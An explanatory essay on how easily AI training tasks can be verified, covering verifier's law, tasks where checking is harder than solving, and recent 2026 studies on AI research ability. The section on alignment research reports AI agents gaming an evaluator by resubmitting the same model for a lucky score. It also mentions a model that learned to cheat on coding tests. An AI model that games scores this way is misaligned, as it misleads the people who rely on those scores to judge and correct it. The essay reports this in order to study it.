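The time each check takes matters because training needs so many checks. Each run of the arithmetic experiments with faulty verifiers needed 128,000 verdicts. If a person had spent ten minutes on each verdict, one run would have taken about 21,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work.

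### Verifier's law and its five conditions

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He calls this verifier's law and gives five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
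- The verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

One of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size, meets all five. Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on this problem by proposing and scoring many candidates. A program can measure the outer hexagon and confirm that the others fit inside it without overlapping, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better.

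Sudoku meets the first four conditions. It fails the last because a grid is either right or wrong, but this rarely matters. Wei notes that averaging pass/fail results over many examples gives a continuous score, and GRPO can learn from any group of attempts that contains both a success and a failure. A graded reward helps most when successes are rare. Partial credit for incomplete Dafny proofs helped in such a case.

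Wei uses adding two 900-digit numbers as an example of a task in which checking an answer takes about as much work as finding one. It is still a good training task, since a computer does the addition in far less than a second. Models in the faulty-verifier experiments learned a similar task well. A task's suitability for training therefore depends on how much computation the verifier needs to check an answer, and checking doesn't have to be much easier than solving.

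How easily a program can check a literature search depends on the task. If the task is to find one paper that meets several constraints, the policy may have to look through hundreds of pages, but the checker needs to look only at the paper it names. If the task is to find every trial of a certain drug, the checker can still easily confirm that each listed trial belongs, but it would have to repeat the search to confirm that none is missing. A stored list of trials would help, but the checker would then count as a mistake any valid trial that the list's compilers had overlooked.

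An essay fails most of the conditions. Readers disagree about what makes one good, and checking every factual statement can take longer than writing the essay did. A business plan is even harder to check, much like Wei's example of a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes seconds to propose and years to test. Profits rank plans on a continuous scale, so a plan does meet the condition that sudoku fails. But the profits arrive years later, and a sensible plan can fail because a competitor opens next door.

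Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, by his own account, almost every popular benchmark of the past ten years meets the first four conditions, which leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. The law seems right as a rule of thumb, with two more requirements from the experiments on training. The policy has to solve the task at least occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce, and the checker's verdicts have to stay accurate as the policy's answers change during training.

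### When checking is harder than solving

NP is a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are very hard to solve. People often assume that checking work is easier than doing it, but NP isn't evidence that this is true in general, because the class includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

Checking an answer can be harder than producing one. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually halts, but no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

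A verifier doesn't have to handle arbitrary programs, though. It can accept only those that obviously halt, such as programs without loops, and reject all others. It can also require evidence. Suppose the task is to produce a product of two primes, and the answer is 10,403. A verifier given only that number has to search for its factors. If the answer also includes 101 and 103, the verifier only has to multiply them and quickly test that both are prime. Dafny similarly requires the policy to supply loop invariants that make its program provable. Such a verifier rejects some correct answers, but this usually does little more than slow training, because the policy learns to write answers that the verifier can confirm.

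Checking is harder when the requirement is that something be absent. It is usually easy to confirm a reported security hole in a program, but confirming that there are no holes requires considering every input an attacker might try. Fixing reported holes one at a time never proves that none remain.

Imperfect checks are tolerable in ordinary life. Reviewers of scientific papers don't need to catch every error, and auditors deter fraud if they have a reasonable chance of finding it. Gaps in a check matter more in training, because a policy that finds one can learn to exploit it every time.

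Despite the impossibility result, developers can therefore train on many tasks by choosing tasks and answer formats that are easy to check. But they can't assume that a model's work on another task will be easy to check just because it was hard to do.

### Turning an open task into a checkable one

Preparation can make a task easier to check. Wei's example is the answer key to a mathematics competition, which makes it trivial to mark an answer without solving the problem. *Rethinking verifiability* separates problems like these from problems that include their own check, such as a programming task with tests. The difference matters after training, because an answer key covers only problems that somebody has already solved, while a program can use the rules of sudoku to check a grid that nobody has solved before.

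Open tasks need more drastic changes. Take the plan for a new café. A developer could turn it into a checkable task in at least four ways, each of which loses something:

- **Multiple choice.** The model reads four old plans and picks the café that stayed open for three years. A random guess is right a quarter of the time, and recognising a good plan is a different skill from writing one.
- **A hidden passage.** The developer removes the paragraph about prices and asks the model to restore it. Any existing text can supply such tasks, but a better paragraph than the original would earn nothing.
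- **A planted error.** A program changes the rent from $4,000 a month to $4,000 a year, and the model has to find the change. The answer is certain, but planted errors may be unlike the ones people make. A model that finds a real mistake elsewhere in the plan would also be marked wrong.
- **A real outcome.** The developer waits to see whether the café makes money. This comes closest to what the owner cares about, but it is slow and depends partly on luck.

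SWE-smith gives a reason to be careful with planted errors. Training on bugs that a model was asked to add gave worse results than training on bugs made by reversing pull requests.

Researchers can avoid the wait for a real outcome by starting from a date in the past. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and had them write proposals, more than 90,000 in all. It then compared the proposals with what researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. The models took up the fields' tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use. (A test like this works only if the model's own training data end before the outcome, since otherwise it could simply remember.)

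Checking proposed ideas against human papers counts a brilliant idea as a failure if nobody pursued it. To address this, *IdeaTaste* had experts review the proposals without knowing which came from a model. The AI proposals that matched no human paper did worst in that review, so they were probably weak ideas rather than missed opportunities.

An easily measured outcome can also be the wrong one to measure. *TastyBench* defined a good research project as one whose paper collects citations quickly. Models were quite bad at predicting citation speed, but the benchmark's developers suspect that it is a flawed measure of quality. Papers can also collect citations because their topic is fashionable or their authors are famous.

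### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

These losses would matter less if training on checkable tasks also made models better at tasks a program can't check. Results so far are mixed. In DeepSeek-R1, the training stage with mostly rule-based rewards improved general chat a little, but the later stage that added a preference reward improved it far more.

Even between checkable tasks, skills don't always carry over. The smallest Tülu 3 model usually met the types of formatting requirement it had trained on but usually failed on new ones. Bad behaviour can also carry over, as it did in the Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tests.

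Comparisons between finished models also suggest that benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance on open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of the research group Epoch AI. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

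RLVR may not explain all of this, because developers also train these models on preferences and written examples, and Epoch's tasks may be harder than the benchmarks. A cleaner experiment would be to train two copies of one model, only one with verifiable rewards, and have people grade their open-ended work without knowing which copy produced it.

### Alignment research as a hard case

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, includes some tasks that a program can check and some that it can't. Some failures, such as flattering users or obeying disguised harmful requests, already have public benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten of these failures. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They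 proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model for about half an hour each, and used the scores to choose what to try next.

The score was designed to be hard to game. For each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator computed the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 50%, 40% and 30% of the gap on three benchmarks scores (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3)^(1/3), or 39%. One that closes 90%, 40% and 0% scores zero, although its ordinary average is higher (43% versus 40%). The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

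The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they reduced most of the failures in open-ended audits, in which another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. This is some of the better evidence that work guided by checkable scores can improve behaviour beyond what the scores measure. But the agents had to use several benchmarks, because improvements from optimising for just one didn't generalise.

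For comparison, 28 researchers with experience of alignment had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. A fairer conclusion is that the agents can try far more methods and cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

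Some agents also tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. None became one of the reported methods. A larger limitation is that people had to choose the failures and the benchmarks, so the agents have no score to improve for an alignment failure that nobody has learned to measure.

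Choosing which research to do is much harder to check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. To get clear labels, the team kept only scores that the researchers were strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs.

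The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Random guessing on that many pairs has a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points, so even the best result is a little under two standard deviations above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

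The human figure is uncertain too. Baig and colleagues estimated it by randomly picking a different researcher's score for each proposal. When they used only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs. A reader of *TASTE* objected in a comment that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

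Most importantly, the labels in *TASTE* record which proposal researchers preferred. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research, so a model's low agreement with the experts doesn't prove that its judgement is poor. *TasteVal* (2026) instead scored judgement about experiments against measured results, and the best model beat the expert baseline. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests cover different kinds of judgement.

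Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first evaluation, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. Together with Epoch's results, this is good evidence of a gap in 2026, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Showing growth would require running the same open-ended tests on several generations of models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs regularly.
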